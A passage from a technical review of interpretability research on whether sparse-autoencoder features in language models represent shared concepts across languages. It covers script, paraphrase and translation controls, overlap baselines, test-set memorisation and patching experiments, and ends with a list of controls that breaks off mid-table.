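A language model can also look for counterexamples while it writes the label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposed competing explanations and tested them with targeted prompts, which produced better labels than writing them in one attempt. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from three language models and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, but warns that the models may share biases. Agreement would not help if all three models were given the same 20 English examples.

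Sampling by language keeps English from dominating the examples and can show where a label fails, as some labels do on Serbian. Rare features require a lot of text. If a feature fires once in 100,000 tokens and 5% of its firings are on French, collecting 20 French examples from mixed text takes about 40 million tokens, four times as many as Paulo and colleagues used, so searching only French text would be quicker.

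To count misses, researchers need texts on which the feature ought to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples that activated a feature and asked for ten similar texts. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with high label scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts did not obviously explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

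Most well-labelled features passed this test, but Tian and colleagues had excluded features that fired too rarely or needed more context than a short excerpt provides, which may have favoured simple features. The new texts also imitate the examples, so if the examples are all in English, the test is unlikely to reveal failures in French. Researchers could instead ask the model for similar texts in each language, but they would then have to check the quality of its writing in all of them.

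The cost depends on how many features researchers want to check. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each would cost $588 with Llama 70B. At that price, scoring the nearly 12 million features that fired in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $70,000 for each language. Scoring a single feature that a paper presents as multilingual would cost less than a cent per language, though researchers would also have to collect suitable sentences.

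## Which test sentences separate meaning from script, wording and format?

To test whether a feature is multilingual, it is better to change only one property of a sentence at a time than to use translations. Besides meaning, a sentence and its translation share cues such as names and numbers, and they usually have the same topic and a similar length.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian makes it easy to change only the script. People write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing anything. Karne (2026) used this in a controlled experiment in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*.

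Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of sentences with professional translations into many languages. They come in roughly equal numbers from news, educational texts for children and travel guides. Karne used each sentence in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and paired each version with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence in the same language and script that differed in length by at most three words, for a total of 3,600 texts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

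Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features fired on the last token of each text at every layer. In a middle layer, about 22 of the dictionary's 16,384 features fired per text. If $n$ features fire on each of two texts and $s$ fire on both, the Jaccard overlap is $J = s/(2n-s)$, so $s = 2nJ/(1+J)$. The last column of the table uses this formula with $n = 22$.

| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
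|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

When only the meaning stayed the same, the overlap was still three times that of unrelated sentences, and it reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The broad pattern also appeared in two smaller Gemma models, in Llama 3.1 8B, and with a dictionary 16 times as large. Differences in tokenisation don't seem to explain the pattern. The Cyrillic sentences averaged 45 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, but this accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts.

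The result depends on reading features at the last token. When Karne used the average or the maximum over all tokens, translations were no longer clearly distinguishable from unrelated sentences. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, so the overlap of 0.50 may be higher than it would be for Serbian and Chinese.

### What survives translation

The paraphrasing model had instructions to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, while the unrelated partners generally have different names and topics. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 therefore includes everything that a sentence shares with its translation but not with a random sentence. Changing the alphabet does not remove this problem, because a model can learn that "Kennedy" and "Кеннеди" are the same name.

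In Karne's counts, much of the overlap seems to come from features that do not represent a subject. At layer 16 of 62, features fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase 4,777 times, or about 16 times per pair. Features whose labels describe content accounted for 1,072 of these shared firings (22%). Most of the other labels referred to spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Features with those labels each fired on about 25 of the 300 pairs, while the content features each fired on about four.

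Some of the non-content features also fire on unrelated sentences, so the baseline already allows for them. But unrelated sentences share only about five features on average, while about 12 shared features per pair here had non-content labels. Common cues may explain part of the overlap that looks like meaning, although the labels could be wrong. By layer 53, content features made up 48% of the shared firings.

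Changing the names in a sentence would show how much they matter. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) created suitable sentences in *Cultivar*, though they did so to test translation systems. They took 200 FLORES sentences with at least two names each and replaced the people, organisations and locations with ones from other places, keeping the sentence structure where possible. A language model drafted the changes, and people familiar with each place corrected them. The collection covers 27 combinations of language and place, including Russian sentences set in Russia.

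Sentences like the invented examples below could extend Karne's design. Each row describes a Russian sentence to compare with the English "The mayor of Boston opened a new bridge".

| Meaning of the Russian sentence | Same name? | Same topic? | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor of Boston opened a new bridge | yes | yes | yes |
| The mayor of Kazan opened a new bridge | no | yes | yes, in another city |
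| The mayor of Boston closed an old bridge | yes | yes | no |
| The soup needs more salt | no | no | no |

If the Kazan sentence overlaps with the English one almost as much as the exact translation does, the name contributes little. If the sentence about closing a bridge overlaps just as much, the measure mostly reflects names and topic and depends little on what happened. Random pairing produces only the kind of sentence in the last row, which is the easiest to tell apart from a translation.

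### Test sentences in the training data

FLORES is public, so a model's training data may include both an English test sentence and its translation. The two could then produce similar activity because the model memorized the pair, even if new sentences and their translations would not.

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of memory can survive rewording. It studies Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning data included FLORES. Bloomz often had BLEU scores between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES into languages such as English, French and Tamil. On other collections, its scores for translating English into Tamil and two other Indian languages were close to zero. The model could hardly translate into Tamil, so it was recalling the Tamil test sentences from FLORES.

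The researchers then reworded the input by having Llama translate the Portuguese versions of the sentences into Spanish, French and other languages. Bloomz still scored above 60 when it translated the new wordings from five widely used languages into Tamil. A paraphrase therefore does not rule out recall, even if it shares few phrases with the original.

Replacing all the names lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered those of Llama 3.1 8B, the control model with no reported training on FLORES, by about 10. Part of the drop was unavoidable because Tan and colleagues compared the translations with reference sentences that still contained the old names.

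Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the names in the references too. Most of the 32 models scored about the same on the changed sentences as on the originals. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 BLEU points, and Gemma 3 1B and 4B gained 0.3 and 1.0. But Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X lost 8.9 and 9.7 points. Those two rarely reproduced the words that had been replaced, which suggests that they had adapted to the style or structure of FLORES without memorising it word for word.

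This is mildly reassuring about Karne's results, which also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest Gemma 3 model. But Chen and colleagues did not test Gemma 3 27B. They also used the development set of FLORES, while the 300 sentences in the Serbian experiment come from a separate test set. Sentences written after a model's training ended would be safer.

### Do labelled features still fire in Serbian?

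Overlap describes whole sets of features. To test individual features, Karne chose ones that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The features' automatic labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory, and another model kept only the labels that described content. Karne then checked whether each feature fired on four other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features did not fire.

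| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses ÷ Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on an English paraphrase. This comparison favours English because only features that fired on the English original were included, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between Serbian scripts is fairer, since neither script was used to choose the features. Labels from a second language model gave almost the same ratio at layer 53, 1.36.

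Even at layer 53, these features fired on 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, compared with only 4% of unrelated sentences in the same script. Whatever they respond to largely carries over to a language that wasn't used to select them, so the misses don't mean that the features only link English and Russian. Names and similar words in Russian and Serbian may help them fire on the Serbian sentences, though.

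Karne suggests that the misses follow the amount of training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in recent Common Crawl collections, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian use is in Latin script. This order matches the order of the miss rates, but the experiment did not vary the training data. The model might have weaker links to Cyrillic forms, or might understand Serbian Cyrillic less well. Larger models did better overall. With labels from the same labelling model, late-layer features missed 54% of Serbian sentences in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, 33% in the 12-billion and 26% in the 27-billion.

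A miss also doesn't always mean that a feature failed to detect its labelled concept. For 60 misses, Karne compared the labels with the features' top examples and with the missed sentences. The label fitted the top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that the label did not capture.

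Reading a feature only at the last token can hide the fact that it fired earlier. One feature labelled "mice" did not fire at the end of the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, which closes with "he added". It might have fired on the Serbian word for mice and stopped before the last token. Cyrillic sentences contain more tokens, so information about the mice may have to carry across more of them, and the test of token counts covered only overlap, not misses. Recording the feature at the word for mice as well as at the last token would distinguish a failure to recognise the concept from a failure to keep it active.

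### Romanised text

Most languages don't have two standard scripts, but software can convert text in almost any of them to Latin letters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, did this with FLORES+ sentences in languages including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. They selected features and neurons that fired mainly in one language or a few, and did so separately for the original and the romanised text.

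The two sets had little in common, with a Jaccard overlap typically below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no such features with English, so writing Hindi in the Latin alphabet did not make the model process it as English. Even removing accents from the romanised Hindi changed most of the set. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so it is unlikely that they were simply unable to process it.

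This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.73 between the Serbian scripts, because the experiments examined different features. To count as language-associated, a sparse autoencoder feature had to fire in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of the tokens, which would exclude a feature for bridges. Verma and colleagues therefore show that features marking a language depend heavily on its script, but their evidence does not extend to features for particular concepts. Karne also points out that romanised text is often artificial, so romanising a sentence can change how natural it is as well as its script.

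The same researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, which keeps the vocabulary and script but destroys the grammar. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the original and shuffled sets often exceeded 0.7. Shuffling would also be useful for testing content features, because a feature that fires equally strongly on a shuffled sentence may depend only on certain words, not on the statement they form.

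The results of comparing scripts depend on the layer. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic with romanised versions. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the representations of the two scripts moved apart, and a simple classifier could distinguish them almost perfectly. Adding a fixed direction to the model's activations could also make it answer a Hindi question in Latin letters, with the content largely intact. Script therefore seems to be partly separable from meaning inside the model.

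In Karne's experiment, overlap between the Serbian scripts also fell sharply near the output. Late layers help choose the next token, which has to be in some script. If a feature fails to fire on Cyrillic text only in those layers, that may reflect how the model prepares its output, and is weaker evidence of whether the model recognised the concept earlier. Comparing only late layers would make features look more dependent on script than they are in the middle of the model.

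### A noun in another language's sentence

Code-switched sentences can separate the language of a word from the language around it. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each of several languages, all ending in a noun. They then replaced the noun with its translation into other languages. For features in Gemma 2 2B that fired mainly in one language, they measured activation on the noun alone and at the end of a sentence.

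When a sentence began in Spanish, the Spanish feature activated more strongly on French and Korean nouns, though less than on Spanish nouns, while the French and Korean features activated less strongly on nouns in their own languages. Both effects were stronger in deeper layers, and stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The features therefore depend on the surrounding language as well as on the word itself. With only five sentences per language, the size of these effects is uncertain, but Deng and colleagues report similar patterns with other languages.

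The same method could test a feature for bridges, though these researchers did not try this. If the feature fires on the Korean word for a bridge after a Korean sentence but not after a Spanish one, it may depend on a familiar Korean context. Firing after both is informative only if the preceding words don't already suggest a bridge. After "the boats passed under the", a model may predict a bridge before it reaches the noun. The feature's response would depend mostly on the noun if the sentence began with something less suggestive, such as "she drew a picture of a".

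### Length

Longer texts can overlap more even if they have nothing in common. Many studies count a feature as shared if it fires anywhere in both texts, and a longer text gives every feature more chances to fire. Suppose each feature fires at random on 1% of tokens. It then fires somewhere in a text of $L$ tokens with probability

$$q = 1 - 0.99^L$$

Suppose each feature fires on a text with probability $q$. It fires on both of two unrelated texts with probability $q^2$, and on at least one with probability $2q-q^2$. With many features, the overlap (the number that fire on both texts divided by the number that fire on at least one) is therefore about $q/(2-q)$. If each feature fires independently on 1% of tokens, the overlap is about 0.10 for texts of 20 tokens and 0.76 for texts of 200 tokens.

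In September 2025, Anthropic found that the overlap between translations rises with text length, and its researchers considered two explanations. One is that spurious firings, or features for things such as position in the text, might accumulate as in the calculation above. The other is that the model might build a fuller understanding of the content as it processes more text, and represent it with features that both languages share.

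To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of English and French versions of the same paragraph, and then the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so accumulated chance firings should affect both equally. The last sentences generally overlapped more, but with unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences did. If features for position had caused the effect, unrelated last sentences should also have overlapped more.

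Both results suggest that context enriches the representation, though the researchers describe the work as preliminary and their text gives no figures. But a richer representation is not necessarily more abstract. By the last sentence, the model has also processed all the names, numbers and other topic clues that the two versions share. Repeating the test with the names changed in one version would show how much the names contribute.

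### Baselines

Unrelated pairs of the same length provide one baseline. An untrained model, like the one Leino and Tiedemann tested, provides another, because it shows what comes from matching tokens alone. To run the same check on features, researchers would need to train a separate dictionary on the untrained model, because a dictionary fitted to the trained model would not suit the untrained model's activations.

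An untrained model cannot detect cues that a model has to learn. It cannot connect "Kennedy" with "Кеннеди", so its overlap for English and Russian would be low even if names explained much of the trained model's overlap. An untrained model is therefore a more useful baseline for pairs such as English and French, which share an alphabet and many tokens.

Features that fire in nearly every sentence also create overlap. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, describe *high-frequency* features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. If firings were independent, a feature that fires on 10% of tokens would fire at least once in 96% of 30-token sentences ($1-0.9^{30}$). All the language-specific features they found in Llama 3.2 1B were high-frequency. The automatic label for one English feature lists numbers,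 dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and proper nouns, and almost any factual sentence contains at least one of these.

Features common to most text can raise the overlap between languages whatever the sentences mean. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), the features associated with any two languages overlapped by more than 78% in a model trained on 90% English text. The overlap was higher for Chinese and Arabic (86.6%) than for French and German (78.1%), even though French and German are more alike. The high overlap may therefore partly reflect features common to most text rather than similarity between the languages.

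Suppose each text activates 50 features, 20 of which fire on all texts. An English sentence and its French translation share 30 features, including those 20, while the English sentence and an unrelated French one share 21. Removing the 20 always-on features leaves 10 shared features for the translation pair and one for the unrelated pair.

| | Translation | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on both | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 1 = 21 |
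| Features that fire on at least one | 70 | 79 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Overlap without the 20 always-on features | 10/50 = 0.20 | 1/59 = 0.02 |

Removing the always-on features halves the translation's overlap but raises its ratio to the baseline from 1.6 to about 12. Subtracting the baseline does not fully correct for these features. If there were 40 of them and everything else stayed the same, the overlap would be 0.56 for the translation and 0.41 for the baseline. The difference would be 0.14, compared with 0.16 when there are 20 and 0.18 when there are none, although the shared content is identical. Dictionaries with different numbers of always-on features are therefore hard to compare, even after subtraction.

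The cut-off for removing frequently firing features can also discard real concepts. About 30% of the sentences in Karne's collection concern travel and tourism, so a rule that dropped any feature firing on more than 10% of the test sentences could remove a good travel feature. Measuring how often each feature fires on a large, varied collection of other text would reduce this risk.

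## Does a shared feature do the same work in each language?

A feature can fire on carefully chosen sentences in every language and still affect the model's output in only one of them. Later layers combine its direction with everything else the model has computed about the token, so its effect can depend on the language of the text. The effect on an output score $m$, such as the score for a particular next word, is roughly

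$$\Delta m \approx f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ rises as each activation increases. Suppose a feature for bridges fires at strength 4 in both an English and a French sentence. If $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}$ is 0.5 in the English sentence, the feature adds about 2 to the score for "river". If the product is 0 in the French sentence, the feature adds nothing to the score for "rivière", though Jaccard overlap would still count the feature as shared.

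The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends checking whether changing a matched feature has the same effect in each language.

### Features that recur but do little

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested features that seem to start a translation. They looked for features that fired reliably on translation prompts in four settings, which used different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese for the text, the translation and the instruction. They found 22 such features in Gemma 2 2B and, by coincidence, also 22 in Gemma 3 4B. They then doubled each feature's strength or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

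A feature that starts translation should improve the translation score when doubled and lower it when removed. Only one feature in each model clearly did both. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature raised the score in all 23 settings tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and removing it always lowered the score. Many of these settings used Arabic, Russian or Vietnamese, which were not used to find the feature. Doubling it had little effect on summarising text or finding names, so it did not improve the model's output in general.

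At least one of the other 21 features still mattered for translation. Removing it from Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in all four of the original settings, but it failed the test because doubling it also made translations worse. Nguyen and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, so they could have missed features that work together. But most of the features had small or inconsistent effects, even though all of them had passed a strict test of firing across languages.

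### How patching works

Doubling or removing a feature shows whether it affects the output. Patching, which copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another, can also show what those activations represent. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching on Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They ran the first prompt and saved the last token's activations at one layer. Then they ran the second prompt, replaced its last token's activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the model finish.

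| Layer at which they copied the activations | Most likely answer | What the copy carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | neither the language nor the concept |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | the output language and the concept |

The model therefore determines the output language before the concept. To transfer only the concept, the researchers copied activations from the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones. The model then output the Chinese word for "book". This would happen if German and French words led to one shared representation, but also if the model kept a separate German representation and could translate it into Chinese.

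To separate these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each activation is a shared part $\mathbf{z}_C$ plus a part for language $\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell}(\mathbf{z}_C+\mathbf{z}_\ell)=\mathbf{z}_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{z}_\ell$$

Averaging a concept's representations from five languages made the right answer more likely than using the representation from a single language, and the same happened in several other models. Averaging keeps whatever the representations share at full strength. If each language had its own unrelated representation, averaging would leave each at a fifth of its strength.

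One of the five words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, which may have helped. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the concept from languages that the new prompt doesn't use. Dumas and colleagues also had the model define averaged concepts in English when none of the averaged prompts contained English, and the definitions were about as good as those from an ordinary prompt. This is strong evidence that the model uses a shared representation, at least for simple nouns. But phrasebooks commonly list translations of words such as "book" and "lemon", so the model could have learned each set of translations separately.

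A patch can also succeed by carrying something more general than the sentence's content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied activations from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layer 16 improved the result by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. Activations from an unrelated sentence improved it by the same amount, because the patch was only switching the output to English.

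The content of the copied activations began to matter one layer later. On reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another, copying activations from the correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Activations from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. Without that comparison, a switch of language could be mistaken for a transfer of meaning. The experiment with "book" and "lemon" is less open to this objection, because the model produced the specific concept that the researchers had copied.

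### Grammar in 23 languages

Patching all the activations on a token cannot show which features matter. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied individual features for concepts such as plural number, gender and tense. They used Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. They trained a dictionary on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text.

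For each concept and language, they also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a sentence contains the concept, such as a past-tense verb. They then estimated each feature's effect on the probe by multiplying the change in the feature's strength by the slope of the probe's score. This method, called *attribution patching*, uses the same kind of approximation as the formula for the bridge feature and doesn't require a separate run of the model for every feature.

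The researchers compared the 32 most influential features for the same concept in different languages. The Jaccard overlap reached 50%, which for two languages would mean that they shared about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. By a similar measure, features for different grammatical concepts overlapped by 14% on average, so features common to all grammar are unlikely to explain the higher overlap between languages.

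Next, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes relied heavily on a small set of shared features. However, the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the probes, which are not part of the model. The model might have used other features to write a past-tense verb.

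To test the model's own output, researchers changed a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For example, increasing a past-tense feature could make the model translate a present-tense sentence into the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended concept and rarely changed other grammatical concepts, but for some concepts one feature was often not enough.

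These results show that a feature can have similar effects in several languages, but not that the effects are equally strong. The researchers had to adjust the feature's strength for each concept and language, often far above its normal range, and the output sometimes became nonsense. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote.

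Grammatical gender could be an especially good test of whether a feature depends on paired translations. The German word for bridge, "Brücke", is feminine, while the French "pont" is masculine. A feature that fires on feminine nouns in both languages should fire on "Brücke" but not on "pont", so a link between the two translations could not explain this pattern. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report results for such pairs.

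### Swapping features between languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether a feature's strength in one language can replace its strength in another. They gave five models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen model.

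The researchers trained dictionaries on the written solutions, allowing at most 128 features to fire on each token. They then paired a token from a solution in one language with a token equally far from the end of the solution in another language. When a feature fired on both tokens, they replaced its strength in one solution with its strength in the other.

| Feature | French solution | German solution | French solution after the swap |
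|---|---|---|---|
| End of a calculation | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Amounts of money | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| French text | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| German text | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

They rebuilt the activations from the changed features, added back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, and ran the remaining layers. They measured the disruption to the model's next-token predictions at the end of the solution by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

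$$D = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the swap. If nothing changes, $D$ is 0. If the probabilities of the only two possible tokens change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, $D$ is about 0.09. The researchers divided the disruption by the number of features swapped and treated a lower figure as a sign that the features were more interchangeable.

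They also trained a second set of dictionaries with an added reward for using similar features on the same problem in different languages. The table shows the share of the 128 features that fired in both languages and the number of layers where the added reward lowered the disruption per feature.

| Model | Shared, ordinary dictionary | Shared, with the reward | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
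| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

The reward made the languages' features more similar, as measured by CKA, at nearly every layer of every model. But it consistently made swapping less disruptive only in the Qwen models. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, yet swapping became more disruptive at most of its layers. A developer who judged these dictionaries by similarity alone would have chosen the wrong ones for Gemma.

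Gemma's ordinary dictionary is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it might seem, because its features overlapped by about 90% even between different problems. At the layer tested, swapping in features from a different problem was slightly less disruptive than swapping in features from the same problem in another language. Many of the shared features therefore seem to reflect what all the solutions have in common.

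Dividing by the number of features also hides how disruptive the swaps were in Gemma. With the ordinary dictionary, the swaps changed the most likely next token 33% of the time, compared with 15% at layers where less than 15% of features were shared. The total disruption was eight times as large, but the researchers divided it by 114 features in Gemma and by about 15 at the other layers, so the results per feature look similar.

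A swap that causes little disruption is ambiguous too. If a feature has the same strength in both languages, swapping it changes nothing, even if later layers use it differently in each. Swapping also has little effect if later layers ignore the feature. Bogdanov and Huang partly addressed this by shuffling the strengths among the shared features, which was more disruptive than the real swap in 13 of 14 comparisons. Swapping in features from a different problem was more disruptive than the real swap in 12 of 14. So the shared features usually affect the output and carry some information about the problem. That information could include the numbers in the calculation, which are the same in every language.

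The study also lacks a useful baseline within one language. The researchers compared each solution with itself, which always gives zero disruption. Comparing two separately written German solutions would have shown how much disruption comes from ordinary differences in wording.

### What the most consistently shared features marked

Bogdanov and Huang examined nine of the most consistently shared features, from four of the models. Six fired on a full stop or colon where the reasoning ended and the answer began. One fired on the word or mark that introduced the answer, such as "ist" in German, "es" in Spanish and a colon in Chinese. The other two fired at the start of a reasoning step or before an answer in JSON, the data format every prompt requested.

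The features fired across languages because the solutions had similar punctuation and the same layout, not because they had the same mathematical content. The feature for "ist" and "es" is more abstract, since it responds to different words in the same role, but it still fires where an answer comes next.

This result was likely because the researchers selected features that fired on the last token before the answer, which is often a punctuation mark. They might have found features for addition or division if they had looked at the middle of the calculations, so these models may still have mathematical features that are shared across languages. The audit shows that a feature can be shared across languages, and even affect the output, without representing the content the experiment was meant to study.

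### Changing the mixture of languages

The models in these experiments had fixed training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varied the mix, training small 12-layer models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. It also trained a model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

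The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its strongest firings were spread across languages. In every mixture, features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, and those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. A model therefore doesn't need English to develop features that fire in several languages.

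The researchers traced which features influenced particular answers. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "men", most languages activated a group of features related to men and women. In the model trained on 90% English, this group was missing from the diagram for Arabic, and the model answered incorrectly. The group appeared for Arabic when English made up only half of the training text.

When the researchers added the missing group's directions to the activations for the Arabic prompt, the model gave the right answer. The later layers could apparently use these features in Arabic even though the Arabic text had not activated them. This suggests that when a feature doesn't fire in one language, the model may have failed to recognise the input, rather than lacking shared processing afterwards. The translation features had the opposite problem, since they fired in several languages but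 often had little effect.

This evidence is limited because the researchers grouped the features by hand and tried a range of strengths until they found one that worked. A strong enough push towards "women" might produce the right answer even if the model does not normally reach it that way. They also found that the circuits for prepositions remained largely specific to each language, so the sharing does not extend to every kind of word.

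The paper's high overlaps between features associated with different languages are also hard to interpret. The paper assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language, so a feature could belong to two languages only if exactly half of its texts were in each, which should be rare.

Comparing the different training mixtures also doesn't isolate the effect of translations. The researchers did not remove bilingual documents from the web text, and they trained a smaller set of models on translations of the same stories. The model trained without English could still have learned from French text that appeared next to its German or Arabic translation.

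### What interventions leave open

If changing a feature has the same specific effect in several languages, later layers probably use that feature. Such an effect is much better evidence of a shared concept than firing alone. But most of these experiments change the feature's activity after the model has processed the word, so they test the effects of its firing but not the causes.

An either-or feature could therefore pass these tests. Suppose a model has learned from phrasebooks to activate one direction for "bridge", "pont" and "Brücke", and later layers use that direction to predict words about rivers and traffic. Removing the feature would make those words less likely in all three languages, and swapping its strength between languages would do little harm to the predictions. Yet the feature might not fire on a description of a bridge that uses none of the three words. A feature that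 responds to a cue common to all three languages could also pass, as the features for punctuation show.

Negative results are also hard to interpret, since a failed intervention on one feature does not show that the model processes the languages separately. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer found that 50 features captured more than 90% of the difference between closely related output languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. Changing selected features on the last token did not switch the language, and even replacing all the activations on that token rarely did, so the model may choose the language using other tokens. For switches to English, replacing all the activations usually worked but changing the selected features did not, so the feature dictionary may have missed the relevant signal.

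Interventions show how a trained model works, but not how it learned to work that way. A feature learned from adjacent translations and one learned from similar patterns in separate documents could respond identically to patching. To find out which kind of text produced the shared effect, researchers would have to run the same interventions on models trained with and without bilingual documents.

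## Which controls would settle the matter for one feature?

Retraining a model without bilingual documents is the most direct way to learn whether those documents produced a feature's response to French, but it takes thousands of hours of computing. Many invariance claims would fail tests that need far less computing, so it makes sense to run those first.

Before testing, a researcher should write down a falsifiable claim that specifies the concept, the languages or media, the layer and what counts as firing. An example is "This feature fires on at least 80% of French sentences about bridges and at most 5% of French sentences about tunnels." "This is a multilingual bridge feature" is too vague, because the researcher could adjust its meaning afterwards.

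### From the cheapest control to the most expensive

1. Write new sentences in each language, leaving out names, numbers and formatting that both versions would share. Include close counterexamples, such as sentences about tunnels and ferries.
2. Sample the feature's firings at all strengths, separately in each language.
3. Try rare and novel combinations, such as descriptions that avoid the word "bridge", or a rope bridge between two tree houses.
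4. Patch the feature and compare the effects on the output in each language.
5. Teach the model an invented word in one language or medium and test it in another.
6. Search the training data for documents that could have linked the two forms.
7. Retrain the model without those documents.

The table lists the results that would favour each explanation.

| Control | Shared concept | Either-or feature | Common cue |
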